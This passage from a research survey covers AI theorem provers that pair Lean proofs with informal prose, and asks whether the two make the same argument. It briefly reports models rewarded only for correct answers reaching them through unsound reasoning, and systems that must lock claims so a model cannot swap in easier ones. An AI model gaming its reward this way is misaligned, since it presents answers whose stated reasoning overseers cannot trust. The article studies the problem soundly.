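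Some of the unsolved problems may also be faulty. ByteDance found significant errors in CombiBench's formal statements and reports its system's score on that benchmark only for reference. The system also "solved" some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose formal versions were trivial or simplified, and the developers left these out of their list of results. *Seed-Prover 1.5* doesn't say how the developers found these cases. A readable sketch might help people notice them, because an easy plan for a supposedly deep theorem is a reason to check the formal statement.

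### Does splitting help, and does the prose?

The evidence for splitting is strong. With two levels of splitting, Hilbert proved 98.4 percent of the miniF2F test problems. Its prover reached 92.6 percent by itself with 1,024 attempts and self-correction, so splitting gained about 6 points. Hilbert proved only about 75 percent without splitting, but that version made just four attempts per problem, so using it as the baseline overstates the gain. On PutnamBench, the gap between the prover alone and the whole system is much larger.

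Varambally and colleagues quote a comparison that keeps the model constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone proved 49.1 percent of the miniF2F test problems in 16,384 attempts. Delta Prover, in which the same model splits problems and repairs its code, proved 95.9 percent with the same number of calls. Some of this gain may come from the repairs rather than the splitting.

Sharing lemmas helps too. When Kung and colleagues removed LEAP's shared graph but still let it split problems, its success rate fell from 83.3 to 73.3 percent on the Basic set and from 56.7 to 40.0 percent on the Advanced set. Each set has 30 problems, so the drops were three and five problems.

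It is much harder to tell what the informal proofs contribute. Replacing Hilbert's reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b cut the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 462 to 88. But the reasoner also writes the sketches, repairs the code and proves some of the subgoals, so the informal proofs may not explain the drop. The weaker reasoner also used far fewer tokens on the problems it solved.

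Seed-Prover 1.5's results are similarly ambiguous. The whole system proved 221 more PutnamBench problems than its Lean prover alone, but the two used different amounts of compute. The Lean prover also reasons in prose before it calls its tools, so it does some informal planning even on its own.

A clean test of whether the prose helps would be to have LEAP or Hilbert write each sketch directly from the formal statement, with everything else unchanged. The published experiments vary the depth of splitting, the library search, the memory and the reviewer, but they do not vary the prose.

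### The Live Lean Triathlon

Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, come closer to measuring the value of each layer. Their benchmark, from the research group Project Numina, contains 110 theorems, from undergraduate to research level, and it can present each one in three ways. One example is the Banach–Mazur theorem, which says that every separable normed space fits inside the space of continuous functions on an interval, with all distances preserved. The prover may receive:

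- only the formal statement
- the statement and a blueprint in prose, which breaks the proof into lemmas and explains each one
- the statement and a formal sketch, with the lemmas stated in Lean and their proofs missing

Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems, using an updated version of Numina-Lean-Agent and blocking internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 40 percent from the bare statement, and 70 percent with either the blueprint or the sketch. Using the blueprint took considerably more time and money than using the sketch, because the model had to translate the prose into Lean before it could work on the gaps. Leanstral, a much smaller model, proved very few theorems with any of these inputs, though it filled some individual gaps.

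So a good plan in prose helped Claude as much as one in Lean, but it cost more. Prose did better here than in Kung and colleagues' test, where giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof brought no gain in 128 attempts. Gemini had to write each Lean proof in one go, whereas Claude could build its proofs up gradually and correct them.

Unlike Claude, DeepSeek v4 Pro apparently gained no advantage from guidance. With a blueprint or a sketch, it proved about as many theorems as Claude, at a lower cost but much more slowly. From the bare statement, it proved more than Claude did with a sketch. Cao and colleagues say that Claude's results highlight the need for structural guidance, and they attribute its lower score to its tendency to stop early. DeepSeek's results suggest that a model that searches for long enough can find its own structure.

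The test had only 20 theorems, so each one is worth 5 percentage points. Some had no complete formal proof when the researchers chose them, which may explain why Claude stopped at 70 percent with both kinds of guidance. The researchers also had an AI agent try to formalize each blueprint, then rewrote the text where the agent failed, adding explicit lemmas or removing inessential steps. A typical published proof, which hasn't been revised this way, would probably help less.

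The test also can't show whether LEAP's or Hilbert's prose is useful, because those systems have to write their own. An expert's blueprint gives the model an idea it may not have had, whereas a blueprint the model writes itself may only record what it could have written directly in Lean.

### What a reader gets

These systems produce proofs that are easier to navigate than a single block of tactics. The theorem has a short main proof, each lemma has a name and a precise statement, and LEAP's graph shows which lemmas depend on which. LEAP also pairs each formal attempt with an informal explanation, and its blueprints state each lemma's purpose in one sentence. Kung and colleagues argue that this lets people inspect why the system chose a step. They give examples but don't test the claim on readers.

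*Seed-Prover 1.5* prints a fairly easy-to-follow sketch for a 1999 Putnam competition problem, which is to show that a polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch handles the zero polynomial first, then writes any other such polynomial p as h²q, where q is always positive. It shows that q is a sum of two squares and multiplies by h² to show that p is too. A mathematician could recognize the argument from the lemmas alone. But the sketch leaves the most interesting part, why a positive polynomial is a sum of two squares, to the proof of one lemma.

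The formal proofs that Hilbert produces may be unreadable. The Hilbert paper includes one for a high-school competition problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed to solve in about 8,000 attempts. The problem is to show that if 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer for some positive integer n, then n is 42. By hand, the proof takes two lines. The first three fractions add up to 41/42, and 1/n is positive and at most 1, so the total lies strictly between 0 and 2. The total must therefore be 1, so n = 42.

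Hilbert's main proof is short and sensible. It writes the sum as (41n + 42)/42n, shows that 42n divides 41n + 42, and shows that the quotient is 1. The divisibility lemma, however, runs to dozens of lines. Its facts, named h₃₁ to h₄₂, often repeat each other, and it contains long chains of tactics to try in turn. Another lemma, `k_one`, has almost no content. It assumes that any k satisfying a certain equation equals 1 and that k satisfies the equation, then concludes that k equals 1. It exists because Hilbert turns every gap in a sketch into a separate theorem, however trivial the gap.

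Hilbert's instructions encourage this by calling for subgoals that one to three basic tactics can prove and an informal proof that is "as pedantic and thorough as possible". This suits a prover that is good at small steps, but a human reader usually wants the important steps emphasized and the routine ones omitted. Hilbert also returns only the Lean code, so readers don't see the informal proof unless someone saves it.

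LEAP's polynomial proof has a milder version of the problem. The blueprint builds each of its k numbers by multiplying cₖ by all the roots except one. Up to sign, this equals c₀ divided by the omitted root, and a person would probably define it that way. LEAP's plan uses products to avoid such fractions, so three of its seven lemmas are identities about collections of numbers with one element removed. Their names, such as `multiset_map_erase_prod_esymm_two`, describe only the operations in Lean. The prose plan explains why the roots are multiplied this way, which a reader would otherwise have to work out from the formulas.

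LEAP's graph can also contain lemmas that the proof never uses, because the model may propose lemmas in case they are useful later. Kung and colleagues mark these with dashed lines in their diagram of one Putnam proof. Such a diagram is manageable for a competition problem, but some proofs are much longer. For a problem posed by computer scientist Donald Knuth, about dividing a network into three closed tours, LEAP started from about 20 pages of informal argument for one part of the proof and produced more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Few people will read that much code, so most readers will depend on the lemma statements and the original 20 pages.

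## 2025 to 2026: testing whether the prose and the code make the same argument

People who read only the prose of a two-layer proof may assume that Lean has checked the argument in front of them. It may have checked a different argument for the same theorem. The inequality from Draft, Sketch, and Prove, 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a, shows how this can happen. Suppose a system writes this informal proof:

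> The inequality is equivalent to 28a² − 10a + 1 ≥ 0. The discriminant, 10² − 4·28·1 = −12, is negative, so the quadratic has no real root and never changes sign. It equals 1 at a = 0, so it is positive everywhere.

The system pairs it with this Lean proof:

```
theorem ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 5 / 28)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` derives the result from one supplied fact, (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. The code completes the square, like the proof that Jiang and colleagues used, and uses no discriminant or root.

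Both arguments are correct, so the mismatch does no harm here. But suppose the prose ended with "A quadratic with no real root is positive everywhere, so the inequality holds." This rule is false, since −a² − 1 has no real root and is negative everywhere. Lean would still accept the unchanged Lean proof, and a reader might believe the false rule.

Giving each sentence its own formal step would catch a slip such as 100 − 112 = 12, because nobody can prove a false equation. It might not catch the false rule that a quadratic with no real root is positive. Lean can accept the step "28a² − 10a + 1 has no real root, so it is positive", because the conclusion is true and `nlinarith` can prove it without the premise. The error would show only if the formal step stated the rule for all quadratics. A good test of step match therefore has to check what each step relies on as well as what it claims.

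### Five conditions for following Euclid

In August 2026, Mao and colleagues set out five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow an informal one. They applied the conditions to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*:

| Condition | What it requires | Who or what checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The segments of prose, joined in order, reproduce the whole informal proof | Script |
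| Atomicity | Each segment makes a single assertion, with any assumptions marked | Human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal version of each assertion and assumption has the same meaning as the prose | Human expert |
| Order | The formal assertions come in the same order as the sentences | Script |
| Citation | Any proposition that a sentence cites appears in the formal proof before that sentence's step | Script |

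Lean separately checks that the finished proof is valid. A script can compare texts and positions, but it can't determine whether a formal claim means the same as a sentence. This is the same problem as statement match, except that the expert now has to judge every sentence.

The Pistis system starts with Euclid's prose proof and a Lean statement of the theorem. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, splits the prose into segments and writes a Lean claim for each, with `sorry` in place of the proof. An expert sends back any bad translations. After the expert approves the claims, the system locks them so the model can't swap a difficult claim for an easier one. The model then proves the claims in order. It may insert steps between Euclid's, but it can't remove or rearrange his.

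Near the end of Proposition 6, for example, Euclid derives that a triangle is equal to a smaller triangle inside it, and he calls this absurd. The Lean proof has to include the reason, which is that the larger triangle's area is the sum of the areas of the smaller triangle and a second triangle, and the second triangle's area is positive. These additions support Euclid's step without changing his approach.

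Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For instance, the citation condition requires a cited proposition to appear before the step, but doesn't require the step's proof to use it. An automated tool could still prove a step in its own way, as `nlinarith` does in the quadratic example. But the conditions keep each departure from the written argument within a single step, a large improvement on letting one command replace the whole argument.

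### What the Elements study found

Pistis produced complete proofs of 92 propositions: all of Books I and II, and 30 of the 37 in Book III. The other seven need concepts, such as the length of an arc, that the underlying formal system lacks.

Following Euclid's text closely exposed gaps and errors that a prover could have passed over if it only had to establish the theorems. Automated tactics failed to justify 33 of the 311 assumptions in his sentences. The researchers marked 17 other gaps, though they note that deciding what counts as a gap is subjective. For example, Proposition 35 of Book III concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid covers the cases where both lines or neither line passes through the centre, but not the case where only one does. The researchers also found two wrong citations in the English edition, one of which cites the proposition on halving an angle where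 Euclid halves a line.

Pistis can also refute an informal proof. One AI-written proof of Proposition 5, about isosceles triangles, included the claim that the angle below the base was a right angle. That angle is always obtuse, and Pistis proved in Lean that the claim was false.

As Mao and colleagues define it, one way to refute a proof is to show that the theorem's hypotheses disprove a step in the proof. Taken literally, this would also refute Euclid's correct proof of Proposition 6, which assumes that one side is longer than another to reach a contradiction. The test makes sense only if such temporary assumptions count as premises.

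Fourteen reviewers who knew Lean and geometry compared Pistis's proofs with those of LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization of Book I that also aimed to follow Euclid. They didn't know which system had produced which proof, and the researchers had removed Euclid's sentences from the Pistis files so that reviewers judged only the Lean code. Over 127 reviews, Pistis scored 4.52 out of 5 for following the textbook's steps, and LeanEuclid scored 3.68. Reviewers preferred Pistis in 73 percent of comparisons for how well the code represented the textbook proof, and in 63 percent for how easy the argument was to follow. The difference would probably be larger against an ordinary automated proof, since LeanEuclid already keeps much of Euclid's outline.

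However, Euclid is a favourable case because he takes small steps, the edition cites the proposition behind many of them, and logicians designed the formal system to model his reasoning. Research papers, by contrast, often skip several steps in a sentence and cite whole articles.

### A format between prose and Lean

Pistis needs a person to approve every translation, which is far too slow for training a model. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tried to reward sound reasoning automatically. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it must decide from given premises whether a conclusion is true or false. The dataset provides the premises in both prose and formal logic, so the model doesn't have to translate them.

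A model rewarded only for correct answers usually reached them through unsound reasoning. On the Hard test set, training raised its share of correct answers from 46.0 to 91.3 percent, but another language model judged only 22.0 percent of its outputs to have both a correct answer and sound reasoning. In one case, the trained model inferred that someone was selfless because she wasn't self-centred, although the premises didn't support that inference.

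The researchers then told the model to write a Lean proof after its prose. It earned the full reward only if the answer was correct and every step passed verification. This happened for 13.8 percent of Hard problems and 4.4 percent of a more difficult set called Extra. Few of the Lean scripts compiled. Those that did were often a single call to Lean's simplifier and had little in common with the prose.

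Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires the model to write formal claims without proofs. After reasoning in prose, the model lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry has a label, up to four premises or earlier steps, a conclusion in formal logic, and the name of the rule that justifies the conclusion. Software turns each entry into a small problem for an automated prover.

One puzzle says that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, that Hattie has moral courage, and that if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect. The model has to decide whether it is true that Hattie does *not* gain respect. After training, it lists two steps:

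| Step | What it uses | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The rule about courage; Hattie's courage | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| 2 | The rule about respect; step 1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect |

If the model had left the rule about courage out of step 1, the conclusion would not have followed from the listed premises. The reward would have dropped from 1 to 0.3, the reward for a correct answer with an unverified step. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1.

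These are the results for the three kinds of training:

| Training | Hard: correct answer | Hard: correct and sound | Extra: correct answer | Extra: correct and sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Prose followed by Lean | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Chen and colleagues write that requiring Lean lowered both accuracy and soundness, but their figures show this only for the Extra set. PRoSFI had a much clearer advantage, raising soundness by 54 points on the Hard set and 44 on the Extra set without reducing the number of correct answers.

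It had a similar effect on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, the share of sound solutions rose from 47.9 to 80.9 percent.

The format probably helps because a small model can state what follows from what, even if it can't write the Lean proof. But the steps in these puzzles are simple enough for an automated prover, whereas a step in a mathematical proof may itself be a hard theorem. The reward depends on the list, not on the prose before it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover all of the reasoning, so a model could write a confused explanation and then a valid list.

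### ProofBridge: similar proofs as examples

*ProofBridge* describes a system that translates an informal theorem and its proof into Lean together. It uses two encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers and are trained to produce similar lists for an informal proof and its Lean version. The Lean encoder processes the sequence of goals that the tactics produce, so proofs with a similar structure should get similar lists. For a new informal proof, the system retrieves the five Lean proofs with the closest lists and gives them to a prover with 1.7 billion parameters. If the result fails to compile or seems to have the wrong statement, the prover tries again, up to five times.

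The developers gave each version of the system 32 attempts at each miniF2F test problem:

| Version | Lean accepted a proof | Lean accepted a proof of the right statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prover, no examples | 75.0% | 40.2% |
| Original prover, random examples | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| ProofBridge without repairs | 89.8% | 55.3% |
| Full ProofBridge | 95.5% | 62.7% |

Random examples made the original prover better at writing valid Lean but worse at proving the right theorem. Well-chosen examples and extra training improved both. Even so, for about a third of the problems, Lean accepted at least one proof from the full system, but none of the accepted proofs had a statement that passed the test.

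The developers use a measure called "semantic correctness" to check whether a generated statement is the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro has to prove in Lean that the statement is equivalent to a reference version, using only a limited set of tactics. The limit is important because any two theorems are logically equivalent, so an unrestricted prover could show that two unrelated theorems are equivalent by proving both.

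This is a careful test of whether the formal and informal statements match, but it doesn't measure whether the proof steps match. The system receives the informal proof, retrieves Lean proofs with a similar structure, and may well follow the same argument. But a Lean proof that used a different argument would score equally well.

### FaithSieve: checking one step at a time

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use Lean to find the first wrong step in an informal proof. They point out that proving the whole theorem doesn't help find that step. If the prose derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that c follows from a leaves both original steps unchecked.

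FaithSieve builds on the chain-of-states approach, an earlier way of translating prose into Lean. A state records what the proof has established so far and what it still has to show. Each Lean tactic changes one state into another, and FaithSieve describes each step of the prose as a change of state too. For example, if a proof splits into cases for odd and even m, the next two states both keep the earlier facts, and one adds "m is odd" while the other adds "m is even".

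The system then works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and writes out the states before and after each one.
2. It scores each step for how suspicious it looks. The system concentrates on the earliest suspicious step and up to six steps before it.
3. For each of these, it writes down what the step has to establish. For a case split, this might be that the cases cover every possibility.
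4. It translates that claim into Lean, and a language model checks that the translation is faithful.
5. A prover tries to prove the claim or, if it looks wrong, to disprove it. Running out of time counts as inconclusive.
6. The system combines the evidence and names the first wrong step, or reports that the proof is correct.

The check in step 4 gives a score between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

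Each part is also between 0 and 1. A translation that keeps the conclusion but loses half the premises scores at most √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Some errors, such as reversing an implication, disqualify a translation whatever its score.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 350 Olympiad-style proofs that GPT-4o had written and mathematics PhD students had marked. A verdict counted as correct only if it named the right step or rightly said there was no error:

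| Method | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| Small steps, reviewed in prose without Lean | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof once | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve with a looser check on translations | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without the small steps | 60.9% |

So adding Lean helped only when the system checked translations strictly and broke the original steps into smaller ones. With a looser check on translations, it did slightly worse than without Lean. When it checked the original, larger steps, it did much worse than a single reading by GPT-5.4. The system may have treated a Lean proof of the wrong claim as evidence for a bad step.

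FaithSieve also did better on 200 university-level proofs, with 84.5 percent correct verdicts compared with 75.0 percent for a single reading. It used about 137 times as many tokens as a single reading, but extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On 200 problems from another benchmark, a smaller model using FaithSieve got 61.0 percent right, while a vote among 241 single readings cost about the same and got 51.0 percent right. (Those problems involved arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets, so they were unlike mathematical proofs.)

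### When the prose changes to suit Lean

A system can also improve step match by changing the prose. Pistis instead keeps Euclid's text intact, which its coverage script confirms, and puts all the extra detail in the Lean proof. Readers get the argument as Euclid wrote it and can look up the missing details in Lean when a step is unclear.

FaithSieve rewrites the proof only for its own use. It instructs the model to delete sentences that just motivate or restate something. Many of these sentences would help a reader, but the final verdict refers to the original steps, so the reader never needs the rewritten version. Rewriting could hide a mistake. Two experts examined 50 rewritten proofs and concluded that 43 had kept the first error unchanged.

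ProofBridge's training data goes furthest, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the informal proofs from the finished Lean code, using an existing solution sketch for about two-thirds of them. This is an easy way to get prose that matches the code, but the prose ends up with the same choices as the code. For the inequality at the start of this section, an informal proof written this way would probably begin with the square of a − 5/28 and not explain why that number was chosen.

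PRoSFI encourages a more formal style, with small steps that name rules such as "modus ponens". That is fine for a two-step puzzle, but in a proof with hundreds of steps it would give the routine ones as much space as the main idea. None of the four papers tests how rewritten prose affects readers.

### Do model judges agree with experts?

Experts can't review every step of every proof, so many developers rely on a language model to judge whether prose and code match, as ByteDance did for the sketches in Seed-Prover 1.5. The most informative comparison with human judgement comes from Wang and colleagues. Two experts reviewed 135 of FaithSieve's Lean statements without seeing the model's verdicts, and settled their disagreements:

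| Experts' judgement | Model accepted | Model rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

Of the statements the model accepted, 89 percent were faithful, only slightly more than the 85 percent it would have achieved by accepting every statement. It accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements. Some of these were trivially true, and others had an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion. Twenty is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval as proof that a statement is faithful.

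The other two comparisons are less direct. Mao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score the Book I proofs for faithfulness. Pistis scored higher on 26 propositions and LeanEuclid on 5, with 17 ties. The human reviewers also preferred Pistis, but by a smaller ratio of 2.9 to 1. The paper doesn't report how often the model and the reviewers agreed on individual proofs. A Claude model also wrote Pistis's proofs, so the model's scores may be biased towards a familiar style.

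Chen and colleagues checked 20 of their judge's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all 10 for the model trained only on answers. For PRoSFI, they found the judge almost entirely right but slightly too strict, because it flagged small faults such as citing an unnecessary premise. This makes it less likely that a lenient judge inflated PRoSFI's soundness scores, though the sample is tiny and the judge's task was to find invalid reasoning, not to compare prose with code.

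These comparisons don't show whether a model can reliably notice when a Lean proof makes the right claims for different reasons than the informal proof. That is harder than comparing two statements, because the judge has to work out what each tactic used.

### Does enforcing step match lower accuracy?

A prover that has to follow the prose will probably prove fewer theorems. A prover that may use any argument can choose the easiest one, and the shortest Lean proof of Euclid's Proposition 6 is a few lines long. Following the prose also means failing whenever the prose is wrong. Draft, Sketch, and Prove sometimes reached a valid formal proof from a flawed draft, and a system that had to follow its draft exactly would have lost those proofs unless it corrected the draft first. Readers would welcome some of that loss, since the system would no longer present a bad explanation beside a valid proof.

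The experiments so far don't properly measure how much harder it is to prove a proposition when the proof must keep Euclid's steps. Mao and colleagues compared Pistis with the same language model without Pistis's special tools on 15 propositions, allowing three attempts at each and up to 12 hours per attempt. Pistis proved all 15 and the plain model proved 6. Both had to keep Euclid's steps, so the result shows the value of the search method, but not how many propositions either version would have proved if it could choose its own argument.

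The study shows that formal proofs can closely follow the steps of informal ones and still have a high success rate when the informal proofs are good and an expert approves the translations. Following the steps closely may also make proofs faster to check. Lean compiled Pistis's version of Book I in 13.3 minutes, while LeanEuclid's took more than seven hours, and 7 of its 48 proofs didn't finish within the one-hour limit. This is probably because Pistis breaks the work into small steps, whereas LeanEuclid often leaves a large part of the argument to one slow command.

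PRoSFI's results are also encouraging, because the model answered slightly more questions correctly when it had to justify each step. Ren and colleagues reported that penalizing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for dropping parts of its plan improved accuracy too, but they gave no numbers. However, PRoSFI's true-or-false puzzles are much easier to answer than theorems are to prove, and requiring DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to include its planned claims is much weaker than requiring it to follow a whole argument.

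A direct test would run one prover twice on the same theorems, with the same informal proofs and computing budget, and require it to follow the informal proofs in only one run. The result would probably depend on who wrote them, because an expert's proof may help the prover find a formal one, while a model's draft may contain errors that mislead it.

However, a system can try to make its formal proof match the prose without proving fewer theorems. It can keep the first proof that Lean accepts, then use extra computing to attempt a second one that follows the prose. If the second attempt fails, the theorem is still proved, and the system can warn readers that Lean hasn't checked the explanation.

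## 2025 to 2026: whether people can follow and use two-layer proofs

A warning that Lean hasn't checked an explanation helps only readers who can tell the explanation apart from what Lean did check. Researchers have barely tested whether people can do this. The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 studies with a total of 39 university students, none of whom were asked to read a long machine-written Lean proof.

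### LeanSide: students write prose and Lean checks it

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system for students who don't know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one, and the system then works as follows:

1. A language model resolves ambiguous references and splits the text into small steps.
2. Another module turns each claim into a Lean lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
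3. A prover tries to prove each lemma. If every proof succeeds, it tries to combine the lemmas into a proof of the theorem.
4. A language model translates the Lean claims and any error messages back into prose, which appears beside the student's own steps. A verified step gets a green mark.

The model in step 4 isn't given the student's proof, so it can't repeat the student's words. If its version of a step differs from what the student meant, Lean may have checked the wrong claim.

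The researchers released 14 questions over 13 weeks of an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra. They also ran 27 two-hour sessions in which a student wrote proofs, revised them using the feedback and commented on it. They analyzed 23 of these sessions but explain only two of the four exclusions. Students could search the web and their notes but couldn't use AI tools. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these students would have done better with a chatbot, a tutor or no help.

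The students submitted 137 proofs. Experts who knew the course judged that 56 were fully correct, 57 contained a wrong step, and 24 were unfinished but had no wrong steps. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as erroneous and 4 as incomplete, but it rarely passed a bad proof.

Users can therefore trust the system much more when it approves a proof than when it flags one. If it flagged all 81 faulty or unfinished proofs, then about one flagged proof in six was correct. A student who gets an error message about a step they are sure of may well be right. One participant said that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to judge a whole proof. But a student with a weaker grasp of the material might abandon a good argument.

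Many false alarms came from the prover, which had to be fast. It relied on a library of small lemmas the researchers had built around the expected solutions, so it could fail on a valid step in an unusual proof. Students also triggered errors by leaving out details a human marker would assume, such as the dimensions of a matrix. Guo and colleagues expect stronger provers to reduce these errors.

### When the green mark belongs to a different claim

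The system is cautious about bad proofs, but users can still be misled by bad translations. The experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones, a rate about ten times as high for wrong steps. Often the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean wouldn't accept such a statement, so the translator corrected it. Lean could then prove the corrected statement, and the student's wrong step got a green mark.

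Students usually noticed when the system mistranslated a step. They agreed with the experts on 83 percent of the mistranslated steps and 87 percent of the faithful ones. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake because the system's version of a step differed from theirs. But they tended to look at error messages first, and in three cases a student missed a mistranslation and made an unproductive revision as a result.

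A faithfully translated step could also pass for the wrong reason. One student discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides equalled zero. Another found that the prover had justified a step circularly, by using the theorem's conclusion. In both cases, step match failed inside a single step, and the students learned of the problem from comments in the Lean code.

The error messages were often hard to use. The experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps identified the real mistake. For unfinished proofs, only 3 of 13 error messages did, but 11 of 13 hints about the next step were understandable. The hints came from lemmas that matched the course's marking scheme, while the error messages came from wherever Lean got stuck. One message mentioned a "conjugate transpose" in a course that used only real numbers. When the student resubmitted the same partial proof,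 the system gave a useful hint instead.

The researchers classified 52 of 87 revisions as progress. In 25 the student got stuck, went in a wrong direction or gained nothing, and in 11 the student resubmitted the proof or added detail for the prover's benefit. (These figures add up to 88, so at least one revision seems to appear twice.)

At the end of each session, the student had a short introduction to Lean's syntax and read the code behind one of their own steps. Of the 23 students, 20 said they needed nothing from the code beyond what the interface already showed. The other three learned something, but from the comments. Many students liked knowing the code was there. Their confidence rose mainly after they compared each translated step with what they meant, and a verdict on the whole proof reassured them less.

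### A test of comprehension

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) studied people reading someone else's argument, whereas LeanSide's users checked their own. In its system, a language model turns a finished informal proof into a Lean proof with the same steps in the same order, and another model links the two. Lean then runs the proof on particular numbers, and the interface shows the results beside each sentence.

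In one example, the theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime for any integer x > 2. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, see that x² − 1 is 3, and find the step that fails. The proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1), which doesn't rule out a prime when x − 1 is 1. The reader can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes on a pair of theorems with this tool and 15 minutes on another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory and put scrambled proof steps back in order:

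| Measure | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on comprehension questions, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Answers that referred to specific steps | 38% | 11% |
| Pairs of steps placed in the right order | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Time spent ordering the steps | 149 seconds | 158 seconds |
| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The small differences in ordering and time could easily be chance, but the gain in comprehension is large. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used preferred the descriptions students wrote after using the explorable proofs. The measured gain matters more than the students' preference. According to Kambhamettu and colleagues, students also liked an earlier system, e-Proofs, that didn't measurably improve comprehension.

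It is less clear how much of the gain came from the formal proof. Students tried an average of 10.8 examples with the tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, and Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of interaction may have driven the results. They argue that the formal proof made this speed possible, but for theorems this simple, an ordinary program could have calculated the same examples. The study is therefore better evidence for interactive examples than for Lean. It also used only four short proofs, and the researchers had to adjust their prompts by hand for some.

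Neither study planted an error in a proof to see whether readers would find it. The reviewers who compared Pistis with LeanEuclid did read Lean, but they rated how easy it was to follow and didn't answer questions about it.

### Why machine-written Lean is hard to read

The proofs that most need explaining are much longer than the ones these students saw. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *ProofOptimizer* that Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 Olympiad has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version. They trace the problem to training that rewards a prover only for correctness, and so doesn't penalize unused facts, repeated steps, speculative tactics or uninformative names like those in Hilbert's proof.

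Automated tactics shorten a proof but hide its reasoning, so a tool that removes clutter may make the argument harder to explain.

### Making proofs shorter

ProofOptimizer first uses a simple checker to remove tactics that do nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process starts again from the shortest valid proof.

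One of the researchers' examples asks for a proof that abc = −56, given these equations:

3a + b + c = −3

a + 3b + c = 9

a + b + 3c = 19

The original proof has 214 tokens. Without the justifications, it reads:

```
have h₃ : b = a + 6
have h₄ : c = a + 11
have h₅ : a = -4
have h₆ : b = 2
have h₇ : c = 7
have h₈ : a * b * c = -56
```

The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
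subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The original justifies its claims in too much detail, but the claims are what a student would write on paper. The student would subtract the first equation from each of the others, find a, and then find b and c. The short version never gives the values of b and c, so a reader has to solve for them or trust `nlinarith`.

Shortening can also make an argument clearer. One 1990 Putnam problem is to show that a sequence starting 2, 3, 6 and following a given rule always equals n! + 2ⁿ. The original proof states this claim three times, each nested in the previous one, before the induction begins. ProofOptimizer cut the proof from 320 tokens to 34, leaving three starting cases and one general step. Anyone who knows induction can recognize the plan at once, although the algebra in the general step is hidden.

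*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) is more cautious. It makes small edits by fixed rules, without a language model, and Lean checks the result. It deletes unused facts and unreachable code, merges near-duplicates, and substitutes shorter tactics for those that finish a goal. It usually leaves a tactic alone if it names a lemma or sets out cases, and it doesn't swap certain specialized tactics for more general ones. These restrictions may preserve some of the clues a reader needs.

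| Tool | Proofs | Reduction in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofOptimizer | 194 for miniF2F | 87.9% |
| ProofOptimizer | 75 for PutnamBench | 57.2% |
| ProofOptimizer | Seed-Prover's for four 2025 Olympiad problems | 43.8% to 53.8% |
| LeanPolish, one pass | 351 for miniF2F | 19.7% |
| LeanPolish, repeated passes | The same 351 | 27.5% |
| LeanPolish, one pass | 5,789 human-written files from mathlib | 0.27% |

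The two tools' figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different proofs and different ways of averaging. But the contrast between LeanPolish's results on miniF2F and mathlib suggests that the clutter is mostly in machine-written proofs. The amount also varies between AI systems, since LeanPolish removed only 0.3 to 0.5 percent of Aristotle's 2025 Olympiad proofs.

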